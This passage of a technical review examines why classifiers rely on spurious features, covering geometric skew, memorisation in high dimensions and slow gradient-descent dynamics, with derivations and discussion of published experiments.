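In another experiment, Nagarajan and colleagues trained a ResNet to tell cats from dogs in pictures whose colour had no relation to the label. They turned each photograph into a single-channel picture and copied it into the green and blue channels at different strengths. Bluish pictures had 95% of the brightness in blue and 5% in green, and greenish pictures had the reverse. About 20 of the 18,000 training pictures were greenish, and the rest were bluish. When all of the test pictures were greenish, accuracy fell by about 20 points or more. The drop was smaller when a tenth of the training pictures were greenish.

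The spurious correlation is in the difference between the two channels. The sum of the channels is the original picture, whatever the colour. The difference, blue minus green, is 0.9 times the picture if it is bluish and −0.9 times the picture if it is greenish, so a greenish animal appears there as a negative. Suppose that some weighting of the pixels gives +1 for every dog and −1 for every cat. Applying it to the sum and to the difference gives these scores:

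| Picture | Label | Score from the sum | Score from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluish dog | +1 | +1 | +0.9 |
| Bluish cat | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| Greenish dog | +1 | +1 | −0.9 |
| Greenish cat | −1 | −1 | +0.9 |

These are the four points of the cow and camel example, with a spurious scale of 0.9 and a correlation level of about 0.999. The sum gives the core feature and the difference gives the spurious one. Unlike the four points, real photographs vary within each class, so 20 greenish pictures can be much easier to fit than all 18,000. This gap in difficulty creates a geometric skew.

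We can estimate how much this would reduce a linear classifier's margin. If we ignore the 20 exceptions, each feature contributes to the margin in proportion to its squared size, which is 1 for the sum and 0.81 for the difference. On a greenish picture the contributions have opposite signs, so the margin falls to 0.19/1.81, or about a tenth of its training value. A linear classifier without an intercept would still classify the picture correctly, but an intercept fitted to bluish pictures could easily outweigh such a small score. The nonlinear layers of a ResNet could have a similar effect. Nagarajan and colleagues describe their own argument for this case as informal.

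In a version with digits, the researchers split each digit unevenly between two channels during training and moved it entirely into the weaker channel for the test, which lowered accuracy. As a control, they split the training digits equally, so the difference between the channels was always zero and could not help a network classify them. When a network was trained on these digits, its accuracy held up in the same test.

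They used a similar control for tangled inputs, in which core and spurious values share a coordinate. They added a line to the last colour channel of every CIFAR-10 photograph, whatever its class, and made the line brighter at test time to imitate a camera fault. A ResNet's accuracy fell by at least about 27 points. The last channel also contained a faint copy of the photograph. When they erased this copy and left only the line, changing the line's brightness no longer affected accuracy. The network had apparently learned to use that channel because it contained the faint copy, and this made the network sensitive to the line too.

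### Artificial features and extreme tests

The controls make the geometric explanation more credible, but the experiments provide little evidence of how often geometric skew causes failures in practice. In the image experiments, the researchers invented the spurious features and chose their scale. In the obesity data, the feature is real, but the correlation comes from how they drew the sample. They worked this way because measuring the norm that core features need requires removing the spurious feature completely, and they knew of no dataset with a natural spurious feature that would allow this.

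Many of the tests are also harsher than an ordinary change of setting, because they completely reverse the correlation. The obesity classifier is 57.2% accurate under this reversal, but would be about 78% accurate if the transport feature agreed with the label for half of the test set.

Nagarajan and colleagues ran a more extreme experiment with many weak spurious features. They gave each digit a second channel of 784 faint pixels, each of which agreed with the label 55% of the time in one part of the training data and 60% in the other. At test time every pixel disagreed with the label, and accuracy fell to zero. In training, the pixels that agreed outnumbered those that disagreed by only about 78 on average in the first part and 157 in the second, so the test reversed the spurious signal and made it five to ten times as strong. The result shows that the network used the faint pixels, but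 almost any reliance on them would cause errors under such a shift.

It is also unclear how much of the failure on new data the two skews can explain. In a workshop paper, *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) built a dataset without any of the spurious correlations between interpretable factors that they could think of. Classifiers trained on it still did worse on new distributions than on the training distribution, which is evidence against the view that careful data augmentation and class balancing would close the gap.

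The finding is consistent with the theorem, which only concerns the weight on a spurious feature. A change in the core features could also produce a gap, but the second of the theory's five constraints excludes such changes. So could a correlation that nobody would list as an interpretable factor, like the one in the cats and dogs example. Nagarajan and colleagues found that a ResNet trained on data with neither skew was not fully robust, and they suspected causes specific to neural networks.

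There is also some evidence that standard benchmarks understate the problem, because averaging accuracy over all the new data can hide failures. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports large, coherent subsets of new data on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. On average, models that are more accurate on familiar data are usually more accurate on new data too, and people have often taken this to mean that harmful spurious correlations are rare. The subsets suggest that these correlations matter more than the averages imply, but they do not identify geometric skew as the cause.

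### Natural data and pretrained networks

Nobody seems to have measured the gap in norms for a natural spurious feature or in a pretrained network's representations, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Researchers still use the theory. For example, *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) cites it to explain why classifiers use spurious features even when a core feature fully predicts the label.

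One obstacle to measuring geometric skew is that pretrained networks mix core and spurious features in their representations. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues, 2023) found that the spurious features in Waterbirds were hard to remove even when they were fully known. Unless they can be removed cleanly, it is unclear what the norm of a core-only classifier would mean.

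The spurious scale is easier to measure, and the scale in the digit task may be realistic. *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) reports the cosine similarity between image representations in UrbanCars, a benchmark in which the background is one of the spurious features. Cosine similarity is 1 when two representations point in the same direction. Pairs of images with the same class and background have an average similarity of 0.630. Changing only the background lowers it to 0.589, and changing only the class lowers it to 0.584.

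For representations of length 1, such a drop is roughly half the squared distance between the averages of the two groups. If we treat the background as a feature with values +B and −B, then 2B² = 0.041, so B is about 0.14. The same calculation gives 0.15 for the class. The background feature is nearly as large as the class feature, and its size relative to the whole representation is close to the one-tenth in the digit task. We can't tell from these averages whether B exceeds the core-only margin, because that margin depends on the images nearest to the boundary.

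Holstege and colleagues measured variance in networks they had fine-tuned on three benchmarks, including Waterbirds and CelebA. A few directions accounted for much of the variance, and linear probes put their weight mainly along them. The max-margin criterion predicts this preference, but a high-variance direction need not be spurious. *BiasFlow* (2026) describes a tool that locates a spurious direction by connecting the average representations of two groups. The tool offers several geometric measures of how the spurious feature and the class overlap, but it does not measure the norm needed to fit the exceptions.

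For language models, the closest evidence comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength*, which describes 1,326 contests between pairs of text features drawn from a set of 37. In one contest, the training data consisted of code with Spanish text and ordinary prose in English, so a classifier could learn either the language or the presence of code. Testing it on Spanish prose and English code showed which one it had learned. Linear probes on the activations of a small language model mostly learned the feature that shifted the average activations more. Lying and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a probe meant to detect them could easily learn a different feature. This pattern was much weaker in fine-tuned models.

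The probe results fit the formula for the case where the spurious feature always matches the label and a larger feature contributes more of the margin. But the two features agreed on every training passage, so the experiment had no minority points and could not test for geometric skew.

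## High-dimensional data: fitting the exceptions with noise

Nagarajan and colleagues suspected that geometric skew arises because large samples contain rarer and harder examples. It may also arise even when all examples are equally hard, because high-dimensional inputs contain many details unrelated to the label, such as the position of each blade of grass in a photograph. A classifier can use these details to fit individual training points, so it can classify most cows by the grassy background and memorise the few that stand on sand.

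### How noise fits a single point

Suppose each input has D independent noise coordinates, each normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of this noise vector is about D, because it is a sum of D squares that average 1. The inner product of two different noise vectors is a sum of D products that average 0, so its typical size is √D. With 10,000 coordinates, the squared length is about 10,000 and the inner product about 100, so the two vectors are nearly orthogonal.

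Adding a multiple of one training point's noise vector to the weights therefore changes that point's score about a hundred times as much as any other point's. A multiple of 1/10,000 raises the point's score by 1 and adds only 1/10,000 to the squared norm. With a core feature of size 1, the same increase requires a weight of 1, which adds 1 to the squared norm but raises the margins of all points at once. Using the core feature gives a smaller norm only if enough points share it.

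Sagawa and colleagues define a classifier as memorising a training point if its weight on that point's own noise vector exceeds a threshold. In their main proof, a weight at the threshold means the noise adds about 0.9 to the point's margin.

### A model with orthogonal noise

The following model is our own. It takes the four-point dataset, in which the core feature is fully predictive and the max-margin classifier ignores the background, and gives each training point its own noise vector. The noise vectors are exactly orthogonal to one another, and each has squared length R. (R no longer stands for the repair norm.) Using a point's noise vector to raise its margin by u adds u²/R to the squared norm of the weight vector.

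First leave out the spurious feature and fit T points. The core weight w_c supplies part of each margin and noise supplies the remaining 1 − w_c, so the squared norm is

w_c² + a(1 − w_c)², where a = T/R.

Setting the derivative to zero gives w_c = a/(1 + a), and the smallest squared norm has the same value:

‖w‖² = a/(1 + a).

With R = 2,000, the norm is 0.05 for 100 points, 0.33 for 1,000 and 0.83 for 10,000. It grows with the sample even though every point is equally easy to classify by its core value, and it levels off at 1, the norm of a classifier that uses only the core feature. With 100 points, noise supplies 95% of every margin, although the core feature alone would be enough to classify them all.

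Now put the spurious feature back, with its contribution s = B·w_s as before, and let a₁ and a₂ be the numbers of majority and minority points, each divided by R. Noise has to supply 1 − w_c − s on a majority point and 1 − w_c + s on a minority point, so the squared norm is

w_c² + s²/B² + a₁(1 − w_c − s)² + a₂(1 − w_c + s)².

Setting both derivatives to zero gives two linear equations:

(1 + a₁ + a₂)·w_c + (a₁ − a₂)·s = a₁ + a₂,

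(a₁ − a₂)·w_c + (1/B² + a₁ + a₂)·s = a₁ − a₂.

For 1,000 training points, 100 of them in the minority, and R = 2,000, we have a₁ = 0.45 and a₂ = 0.05. The table shows the solutions for two scales of the spurious feature.

| | B = 10 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core contribution, w_c | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Spurious contribution, s | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| Noise contribution on a majority training point | 0.18 | 0.53 |
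| Noise contribution on a minority training point | 1.50 | 0.91 |
| Margin of a new minority point, without its noise | −0.50 | 0.09 |

With B = 10, the classifier fits the majority mainly with the background and the exceptions with noise. Its squared norm is 0.16, less than half of the 0.33 it would need without the spurious feature. Nearly three quarters of that 0.16 comes from memorising the 100 exceptions.

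Memorisation does not help with new points, because their noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to those in the training set. For instance, if the squared length of 2,000 is spread over 20,000 coordinates, noise typically changes a new point's score by only about 0.11. That is far too little to correct a margin of −0.50, so the classifier gets almost all new minority points wrong. With B = 1, the core feature contributes more than the spurious one, but the remaining margin is so small that noise still causes errors on roughly a quarter of new minority points.

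The example also has a geometric skew in the earlier sense, because without the spurious feature, fitting the exceptions takes 38% of the norm needed to fit all the points. With this skew, Nagarajan and colleagues' proof gives a lower bound of 0.22 on the spurious contribution, about a third of the actual contribution.

### When the spurious feature outweighs the core feature

Solving the two equations in general shows that s is larger than w_c when

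n₁ − n₂ > (n₁ + n₂)/B² + 4n₁n₂/R,

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of majority and minority points. In the example, the left side is 800. The right side is 190 for B = 10 and 1,180 for B = 1, and the two sides are equal when B is about 1.3.

The last term in the inequality measures how hard it is to memorise the exceptions. If the noise vectors are short, this term is large and the classifier has to use the core feature. The term also grows with the square of the sample size, while the others grow only in proportion to it. So if the training set in the example grows while the share of exceptions stays the same, the core feature overtakes the spurious one at about 4,400 points. A larger training set does not have this effect if the noise vectors also get proportionally longer.

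The inequality cannot hold if B is 1 or less, so an exact core feature then always contributes more than the spurious one, however easy memorisation is. In the UrbanCars measurements, the class and the background were about the same size, which corresponds to B of about 1. The model would then predict smaller margins on minority images rather than a general failure on them. But real classes also vary in shape and colour, which the model leaves out.

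*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar comparison with gradient descent. The spurious feature agreed with the label on 90% of training points and was five times as large as the core feature. Without noise coordinates, the classifier first learned the spurious feature and then shifted to the core feature to fit the exceptions, after which it also classified new exceptions correctly. With noise coordinates, it fitted the training exceptions without this shift and failed on new ones.

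### Larger models and noisy core features

Sagawa and colleagues developed the memorisation argument from an observation about model size. They trained classifiers of increasing size on 3,000 synthetic points, 90% of them in the majority. The core feature in these data consists of 100 noisy coordinates, and even the best classifier that uses only their average misclassifies about 16% of points in every group.

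To vary model size, they computed different numbers of random features from the inputs and fitted a logistic regression to them. They gave each of the four groups the same total weight in the loss, because otherwise the error on the worst group was high at every size. With this weighting, the lowest worst-group error among smaller models was 28.5%. For very large models, which fitted every training point, worst-group error levelled off at about 55%, even though their average error was lower.

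Extra capacity stopped doing harm when the researchers removed the spurious signal by centring its coordinates on zero. A very large model then had the lowest worst-group error. Extra capacity also did no harm when the four groups were the same size. It was therefore harmful only when the data had both a spurious feature and too few exceptions.

They found the same pattern in images. On CelebA, the worst-group error was 25.6% for the narrowest network and over 60% for networks wide enough to fit every training image. On Waterbirds, it was 26.6% for a model with 90 random features and at least 42.4% for models that fitted the whole training set. In both datasets, the picture determines the label, but the Waterbirds classifiers used features from a frozen network, and those features may represent the bird less exactly than the picture does.

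*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) gives some evidence that networks memorise minority examples in a small portion of their neurons. Intervening on selected parts of the network greatly reduced accuracy on the minority but had little effect on the majority.

### Counting the points to memorise

Sagawa and colleagues' theorem covers a simpler, linear version of their simulation. Each input has one core coordinate, one spurious coordinate and N noise coordinates. The core coordinate equals the label plus noise with a variance of at least 1, so it does not fully predict the label. The spurious coordinate equals +1 or −1 plus very little noise. The noise vectors have a squared length of about R, regardless of N.

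The proof compares two ways of fitting the training set.

**Using the spurious feature.** A spurious weight of about 1.3 gives every majority point a sufficient margin. The same weight lowers the margins of minority points by up to about 1.6, so noise has to add about 2.6 to each of them. If n_min is the number of minority points, the squared norm is at most about

1.7 + 6.8·n_min/R.

When the core noise has variance 1, about 16% of all points have a core value on the wrong side of zero. A classifier that uses the core feature has to memorise these points, because a larger core weight only makes their margins worse. They occur in both the majority and the minority, so the squared norm is at least a constant times n/R, where n is the size of the whole training set.

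The first classifier memorises only the exceptions, while the second memorises a constant share of all points. When exceptions are rare enough, the first has the smaller norm. The full proof also covers classifiers that use both features, and shows that the max-margin classifier memorises at most one majority point in 200, so few that it must rely on the spurious feature.

The theorem requires at least 100 minority points and at least 2,000 majority points per minority point. It also requires R to be at most n_maj/360,000, where n_maj is the number of majority points, so that memorising many points takes a large norm. If N is large enough, the worst-group error of the max-margin classifier is then at least 2/3 with high probability. By contrast, Sagawa and colleagues prove that a classifier without noise coordinates has a worst-group error below 1/4 when the core noise has variance 1, the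 spurious feature is noiseless, the groups are weighted equally and data is unlimited.

These conditions are much more extreme than the simulation's, where one point in ten was an exception. The result also depends on the noise in the core feature. The spurious feature has a size of about 1, and in the model above an exact core feature always outweighs a spurious feature of that size. Sagawa and colleagues acknowledge that their setting favors the spurious feature by making it less noisy than the core feature.

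### A theorem for an exact core feature

Puli and colleagues prove a result for a core feature that is fully predictive. Each input in their setting consists of the label itself, a spurious value of +B or −B, and noise coordinates with variance 1. The total number of coordinates is d, and k of the n training points are exceptions. They prove that the spurious feature contributes more than the core feature to the score of the max-margin classifier, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n), under these conditions:

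- n is larger than some constant.
- Fewer than a tenth of the training points are exceptions, so k < n/10.
- The dimension is large enough to memorise them: d ≥ C₁·k·log(3n).
- The spurious feature is large enough: B > C₂·√(d/k).

When these conditions hold, the classifier gets at least half of new minority points wrong.

This proof also compares norms. One classifier ignores the core feature and gives the spurious feature a contribution of about 1. It adds the noise vectors of the exceptions to the weights, each multiplied by its label and by roughly 2/d. This raises the margin of each exception by about 2, enough to offset the spurious feature. The effect on majority points is much smaller, because their noise vectors are nearly orthogonal to the ones in the sum. The squared norm is about

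4k/d + 1/B².

Any classifier that relies at least as much on the core feature has a squared norm of at least roughly

1/(4 + d/(10k)),

which is close to 10k/d when d is much larger than k. The first classifier therefore has the smaller norm as long as 1/B² is not too large, which the last condition ensures.

That condition on B is fairly easy to meet. In the proof, C₂ is about 0.69, so with 100 exceptions the spurious feature needs to be only about 7% as long as the noise vector.

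The condition on the dimension is far stricter. The constants in the proof make C₁ about 5.6 million, so a training set of 1,000 points with about 100 exceptions would need more than four billion dimensions. C₁ is this large because the proof allows only very small random overlaps between noise vectors, and the true threshold could be much lower.

Puli and colleagues also draw a corollary for classifiers with fewer weights than training points, which matters because many explanations for the use of spurious features rely on overparameterisation. With these constants, however, the corollary allows a single exception only when there are more than 100 million training points.

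Their experiment is much smaller. They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 points with d = 300, B = 10 and a correlation level of 0.9. The classifier fitted the training set perfectly, but its test accuracy was about 90% on majority points and only about 30% on minority points.

We doubt that this experiment shows what the max-margin classifier does. We estimated the classifier's weights for these settings with Gordon's inequality, a standard tool for Gaussian random matrices. By this estimate, the core feature contributes about 0.99 and the spurious feature about 0.09, so the classifier should get almost all new minority points right. The low accuracy probably means that training was far from the max-margin limit, even though the training loss had fallen to about one billionth.

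However, the same estimate supports the corollary's main point. With 1,000 training points, the spurious feature overtakes the core feature at about 750 dimensions, which is far fewer than the theorem requires and fewer than the number of points. At 800 dimensions, the estimate predicts 50% test accuracy when nine tenths of the test points are in the minority. Puli and colleagues report about 50% for a run with 800 dimensions and a very small penalty on the weights.

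### Beyond the max-margin classifier

Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022) prove in *Malign Overfitting* that, in some high-dimensional settings, memorisation is a problem for every learning method that separates the training data with a margin, even a very small one. This includes methods that don't look for the smallest norm.

The training data come from two environments, such as two hospitals. Each input is the sum of a core vector multiplied by the label, a spurious vector multiplied by the label and by a number θ, and Gaussian noise. In the first environment, θ is 1, so the sign of the spurious term always matches the label. In the second, θ is lower and may be zero or negative. The learning method is given each point's environment. Its robust error is its highest error over all values of θ from −1 to 1.

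The core feature is noisy, so it does not fully predict the label, but its error can be arbitrarily small. It can be small enough that the core direction alone separates the whole training set with 99% probability. A robust classifier that fits all the data therefore exists, but the theorem shows that no method can reliably find it from the data. For suitable dimensions and feature strengths, any learned classifier that separates the training points with the specified margin has a robust error of at least 1/2, with probability at least 99%. In the same setting, a method that does not have to separate all the training points can achieve a robust error close to zero.

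The proof relies on the core and spurious vectors pointing in random directions that are not given to the method in advance. In a very high-dimensional space, any part of the weight vector that is not a combination of training points is almost certainly nearly orthogonal to both vectors. The useful part of the classifier is therefore a weighted sum of training points, each multiplied by its label.

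The classifier is a weighted sum of the training points. Noise makes up most of each input, so a point gets much of its margin from its own term in this sum. The weights on the points in the first environment must therefore have a large enough total to give all of those points a margin. But each of these points also contains the spurious vector, so adding them up gives the classifier a spurious component. Once this component contributes as much as the core one, the classifier mislabels at least half of the points when the correlation is reversed.

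For this to happen, both features must be weak compared with the noise. The spurious feature must also be sufficiently stronger than the core feature, unless the second environment is very small. The theorem allows features of similar strength if the second environment has at most N₁²γ²/288 points, where N₁ is the number of points in the first and γ is the required margin relative to the typical length of an input. Even at the largest margin the theorem covers, this limit is only about one point in 4,600.

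Wald and colleagues tested the prediction in a simulation with 800 points from the first environment and 100 from the second. They compared ordinary training with five methods designed to reduce reliance on spurious features. In low dimensions, these methods improved robust accuracy considerably. As the dimension grew, all of them began to fit the training set perfectly, and their advantage over ordinary training faded. On Waterbirds, a penalty meant to equalise false-negative rates across backgrounds reduced the gap only until the classifier had about 1,000 random features and began to fit every training image.

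## Statistical skew: why gradient descent is slow to drop a spurious feature

Geometric skew and memorisation both affect the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent reaches only after infinite training. Real training stops earlier, and the resulting classifier can rely on a spurious feature that the max-margin classifier would ignore. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to statistical skew, an excess of majority points over minority points.

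Their test case is the four-point dataset, where the max-margin classifier gives the background no weight. They trained a linear classifier on 2,048 of these points with the logistic loss, a spurious scale of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001. The spurious weight's share of the weight norm seemed to level off, and at a higher value when the correlation level p was higher, although the spurious weight should have become negligible next to the core weight.

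### The first step

The weights start at zero, so every point has a margin of zero and the same influence on the first step. With the exponential loss, gradient descent moves the weights along the average of y·x over the training set. Every point pushes the core weight up by 1. A share p of the points pushes the spurious weight up by B and the rest push it down by B, which leaves

pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B.

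For p = 0.9 and B = 1, the spurious weight therefore initially grows 80% as fast as the core weight. For p = 0.5, it does not grow.

After the first step, majority points have larger margins than the exceptions because both features add to their margins. A point's contribution to the gradient shrinks exponentially as its margin grows, so the contributions of majority points shrink faster. Eventually the 10% of points that are exceptions push the spurious weight down as hard as the other 90% push it up, and the weight stops changing. It stops at a positive value because at zero all points would have equal margins, and the more numerous majority points would still push the weight up.

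According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the classifier picks up the spurious correlation in the first gradient step, and later gradients are too small to remove it in a reasonable time. In the four-point dataset, small steps never reduce the spurious weight. The core weight can only outgrow it, which happens slowly because each point's contribution to the gradient shrinks as its margin grows.

### The exact solution

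For B = 1 and the exponential loss, we can calculate the weights at every moment of training. Nagarajan and colleagues do this in an appendix, but it contains some sign errors, so we start again from the loss. Suppose the steps are very small, and let t be the learning rate times the number of steps. Without an intercept, the loss is

L = p·e^(−m₁) + (1 − p)·e^(−m₂),

where m₁ = w_c + w_s is the margin of a majority point and m₂ = w_c − w_s that of a minority point. Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

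dw_c/dt = p·e^(−m₁) + (1 − p)·e^(−m₂),

dw_s/dt = p·e^(−m₁) − (1 − p)·e^(−m₂).

Adding and subtracting these equations gives

dm₁/dt = 2p·e^(−m₁) and dm₂/dt = 2(1 − p)·e^(−m₂).

Each margin now has its own equation. The reason is that for B = 1, majority and minority points are orthogonal, so a step that fits one group leaves the margins of the other unchanged. The first equation means that e^(m₁) grows at the constant rate 2p, starting from 1. The second works the same way, so

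w_c + w_s = ln(1 + 2pt),

w_c − w_s = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

Half the difference is the spurious weight, which rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and stays there. Half the sum is the core weight, which keeps growing roughly as ln t. The ratio of the two therefore falls only as 1/ln t:

| Correlation level p | Limit of w_s | w_s/w_c at t = 1,000 | At a million | At a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
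| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.17 | 0.083 | 0.041 |
| 0.99 | 2.30 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.088 |
| 0.999999 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.32 |

For p = 0.9, training a billion times longer reduces the ratio from 0.17 to 0.041. It would not reach 0.01 until t is about 10⁴⁸. With a learning rate of 0.001, even reaching t = 1,000 takes a million steps.

This is hard to see from the training loss, which is about 1/t. At p = 0.9, the ratio is still 0.054 when the loss has fallen to one billionth. This may be why Puli and colleagues' linear experiment still seemed far from the max-margin limit when it ended at about that loss.

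The logistic loss behaves almost identically. The same steps give m₁ + e^(m₁) = 1 + 2pt and the corresponding equation for m₂. For p = 0.9, the ratio at t = 1,000 is 0.173 instead of 0.171. The only visible difference is that the spurious weight rises about 4% above its limit before coming back down.

### The rate for other datasets

Nagarajan and colleagues' Theorem 2 extends the logarithmic rate to any task that meets their five constraints. It requires the core features to have the same distribution in the majority and minority points of the training set, so there is no geometric skew and the max-margin classifier ignores the spurious feature. The theorem also assumes the exponential loss, very small steps, weights that start at zero, and no intercept.

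The condition on the core features makes the problem manageable because it splits the loss into two factors. If s = B·w_s is the spurious contribution, as before, the loss is

(the average of e^(−core contribution)) × (p·e^(−s) + (1 − p)·e^(s)).

The second factor is smallest at s = ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), whatever the core weights are. s starts at zero and rises towards this value but cannot pass it, while the core contribution grows in proportion to ln t, by the theorem of Soudry and colleagues.

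In its full form, the theorem bounds the ratio of the spurious contribution to the core contribution on every training point. Let M be the largest margin that the max-margin classifier gives any training point, and let K = 2(2M − 1)/B². Once t is large enough, the ratio is at least a constant times

ln[(K + p)/(K + √(p(1 − p)))] / (M·ln(t + 1))

and at most a constant times

ln(p/(1 − p)) / ln(t + 1).

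Both expressions are zero at p = 0.5 and increase with p. The theorem excludes p = 1 because, without exceptions to the correlation, nothing stops the spurious weight from growing. In their slides, Nagarajan and colleagues summarise the result as the level of spurious correlation divided by log t. Earlier work had shown that gradient descent can approach the max-margin direction this slowly, but not how the speed depends on the correlation.

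The bounds are far apart. The proof gives a constant of ½ for the lower bound and 1 for the upper bound. In the four-point dataset with p = 0.9 and B = 1, the bounds on the ratio at t = 1,000 are 0.017 and 0.32, and the exact value is 0.17.

The spurious scale B appears only in the lower bound, through K. A small B makes K large and the bound weak, because gradient descent takes longer to learn the correlation from a small feature. In the four-point dataset, the scale eventually stops mattering, because for any B the spurious contribution approaches ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and the core contribution grows as ln t. With a larger B, a smaller weight makes the same contribution.

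### When the leftover weight causes errors

In the four-point dataset with B = 1, the leftover weight on the spurious feature causes no errors. Both margins are positive from the first step on, so the classifier labels cows on sand correctly throughout training.

A ratio of 0.17 changes a prediction only if the spurious value is about six times as large as the core value and points the other way. For this to happen, the test data would need a reversed correlation and either much stronger backgrounds or animals whose shape is much less typical than in training. The harm from a statistical skew therefore depends on the scale of the features and on how the test data differ from the training data.

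When exceptions are very rare, smaller changes of this kind are enough to cause errors on them. With p = 0.999999, the margins at t = 1,000 are 7.6 for majority points and 0.002 for exceptions. The classifier then gets an exception wrong if its core value is just 0.1% smaller than in training.

### Copying the majority

To test whether statistical skew also affects neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues separated it from geometric skew by copying training points. Copying points leaves the max-margin classifier unchanged but alters the average that gradient descent follows.

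They began with 30,000 handwritten digits, in the same two classes as before, and gave each image a second channel whose pixels were either all off or all on. The control set had 60,000 images. It contained each digit twice, once with the channel value that agreed with its label and once with the other value. For the skewed set, they copied the images whose channel agreed with the label until these outnumbered the rest by 10 to 1, for a total of 330,000. They trained a fully connected network on each set, then changed both the brightness of the extra channel and its correlation with the label.

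The network trained on the skewed set lost more accuracy. At the same batch size, it also takes 5.5 times as many gradient steps per pass through the data. If the linear theory carried over, the extra steps should have made it rely less on the channel.

The CIFAR-10 version used 5,000 photographs and the ten patterns of coloured lines from the earlier experiment. Each photograph appeared once with every pattern, which gave a control set of 50,000 images in which the pattern carried no information about the class. To make the skewed set, the researchers added 405,000 copies of images whose pattern matched their class. They describe the resulting ratio as 10 to 1, but by their own counts it was 410,000 matching images to 45,000 others, or about 9 to 1. A ResNet trained on the skewed set was again less robust than one trained on the control set.

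The control network also lost some accuracy. Part of that drop may have nothing to do with correlations, since changing the brightness of the lines also produces images unlike any in training. The effect of the skew is therefore only the difference between the two networks' drops in accuracy.

These experiments show that networks are affected by how often a point appears, which the max-margin account leaves out. They do not show that the effect fades with further training. A linear classifier approaches a single max-margin solution, but a network can fit the same data in many ways, and duplicating points may permanently change which solution it learns.

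The researchers tracked the decline over time only for a linear classifier on the obesity data. They built two training sets of 500 people, each with equal numbers of distinct majority and minority points. They duplicated majority points so that the majority made up 75% of one set and 85% of the other. Over up to 10,000 passes (t of about 1,600), the weight on public transport fell slowly towards a final value close to zero. It fell more slowly in the set with the larger majority.

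### How training begins in neural networks

Later work on training dynamics deals with two problems. In the first, training converges to a classifier that ignores the spurious feature, but does so slowly, as in the four-point dataset. In the second, training converges to a different solution, so training for longer would not help.

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) study the beginning of training. They trained a ResNet on Waterbirds and, for pictures of landbirds on land, recorded its outputs for the full picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird.

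Their theorem covers networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a linear model. They assign a strength to each feature and show that, for some time after the start, expected margins are positive on majority points and negative on exceptions if

(spurious strength) × (2p − 1) > (core strength).

The same condition applies to the four-point dataset if we measure each feature's strength by its squared size. The first step adds to the core and spurious contributions in the ratio 1 to (2p − 1)B², so exceptions start with negative margins when (2p − 1)B² is greater than 1. For p = 0.9, this happens when B is above about 1.12.

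Fazla and Hashemi's theorem does not specify how long this phase lasts. In the four-point dataset, it is short. If B is very large, the spurious contribution reaches its balance almost at once, and the core contribution overtakes it when t is about 3.3 for p = 0.9 and about 480 for p = 0.999. For rare exceptions, the time is roughly 1/(2(1 − p)), so halving their share doubles it. The early errors therefore come from slow convergence, at least in this linear case. The classifier classifies the exceptions correctly long before the spurious weight becomes negligible.

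### A core feature that is harder to learn

The delay can be much more serious when the core feature is nonlinear. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, analyse a two-layer network whose inputs have d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is determined by whether the first two coordinates differ (exclusive or, or XOR), and neither predicts it alone. The third coordinate is the spurious feature, which agrees with the label on a share p of the points, and the rest are noise. Training uses stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a small batch of new examples.

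In the proof, training begins with a very short phase in which each neuron's spurious weight takes on the same sign as its output weight. The spurious weights then grow exponentially. The weights for the XOR rule also grow exponentially, but they get a much smaller initial push. Once the spurious weights are large, majority points have large margins and contribute little to the gradient. Because these points make up nearly all of the data, the XOR weights then almost stop growing.

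LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that if the share of exceptions shrinks faster than 1/log d as the dimension d grows, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the exceptions. This holds after about as much training as would be enough to learn the XOR rule if the spurious coordinate were absent.

The theorem does not cover later training or a fixed share of exceptions. In simulations with 100 dimensions and a large enough share of exceptions, some neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the spurious feature. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly.

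LaBonte and Muthukumar also solve a simplified model with a single neuron. Without the XOR weights, the spurious contribution in this model settles at ln(p/(1 − p)), which is twice the limit in the four-point dataset. The XOR weights then grow exponentially at the rate

2p(1 − p)·ln(p/(1 − p)).

This rate is 0.40 for p = 0.9, 0.091 for p = 0.99 and 0.014 for p = 0.999. The core feature therefore takes longer to overtake the spurious one when there are fewer exceptions, but it does overtake it.

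The result mainly concerns slow learning of the core feature, although a preference for simple features determines which feature the model learns first. It also falls outside the setting of Nagarajan and colleagues, where a linear boundary separates the classes.

### Large learning rates

In the exact solution above, the learning rate affects only how many steps it takes to reach a given t. If this were true of real networks, a small learning rate with more steps would give the same classifier as a large one.

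Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that networks trained with larger learning rates relied less on spurious features, up to the point where training became unstable. They kept the learning rate constant during each run and, in most cases, trained until the network classified every training example correctly. The choice of rate changed accuracy on test data without the spurious correlation by as much as 50 percentage points. On coloured digits, the difference was about 4 points for a fully connected network, 23 for an 18-layer ResNet and 31 for a 50-layer one. The benefit also appeared with Adam and other optimisers.

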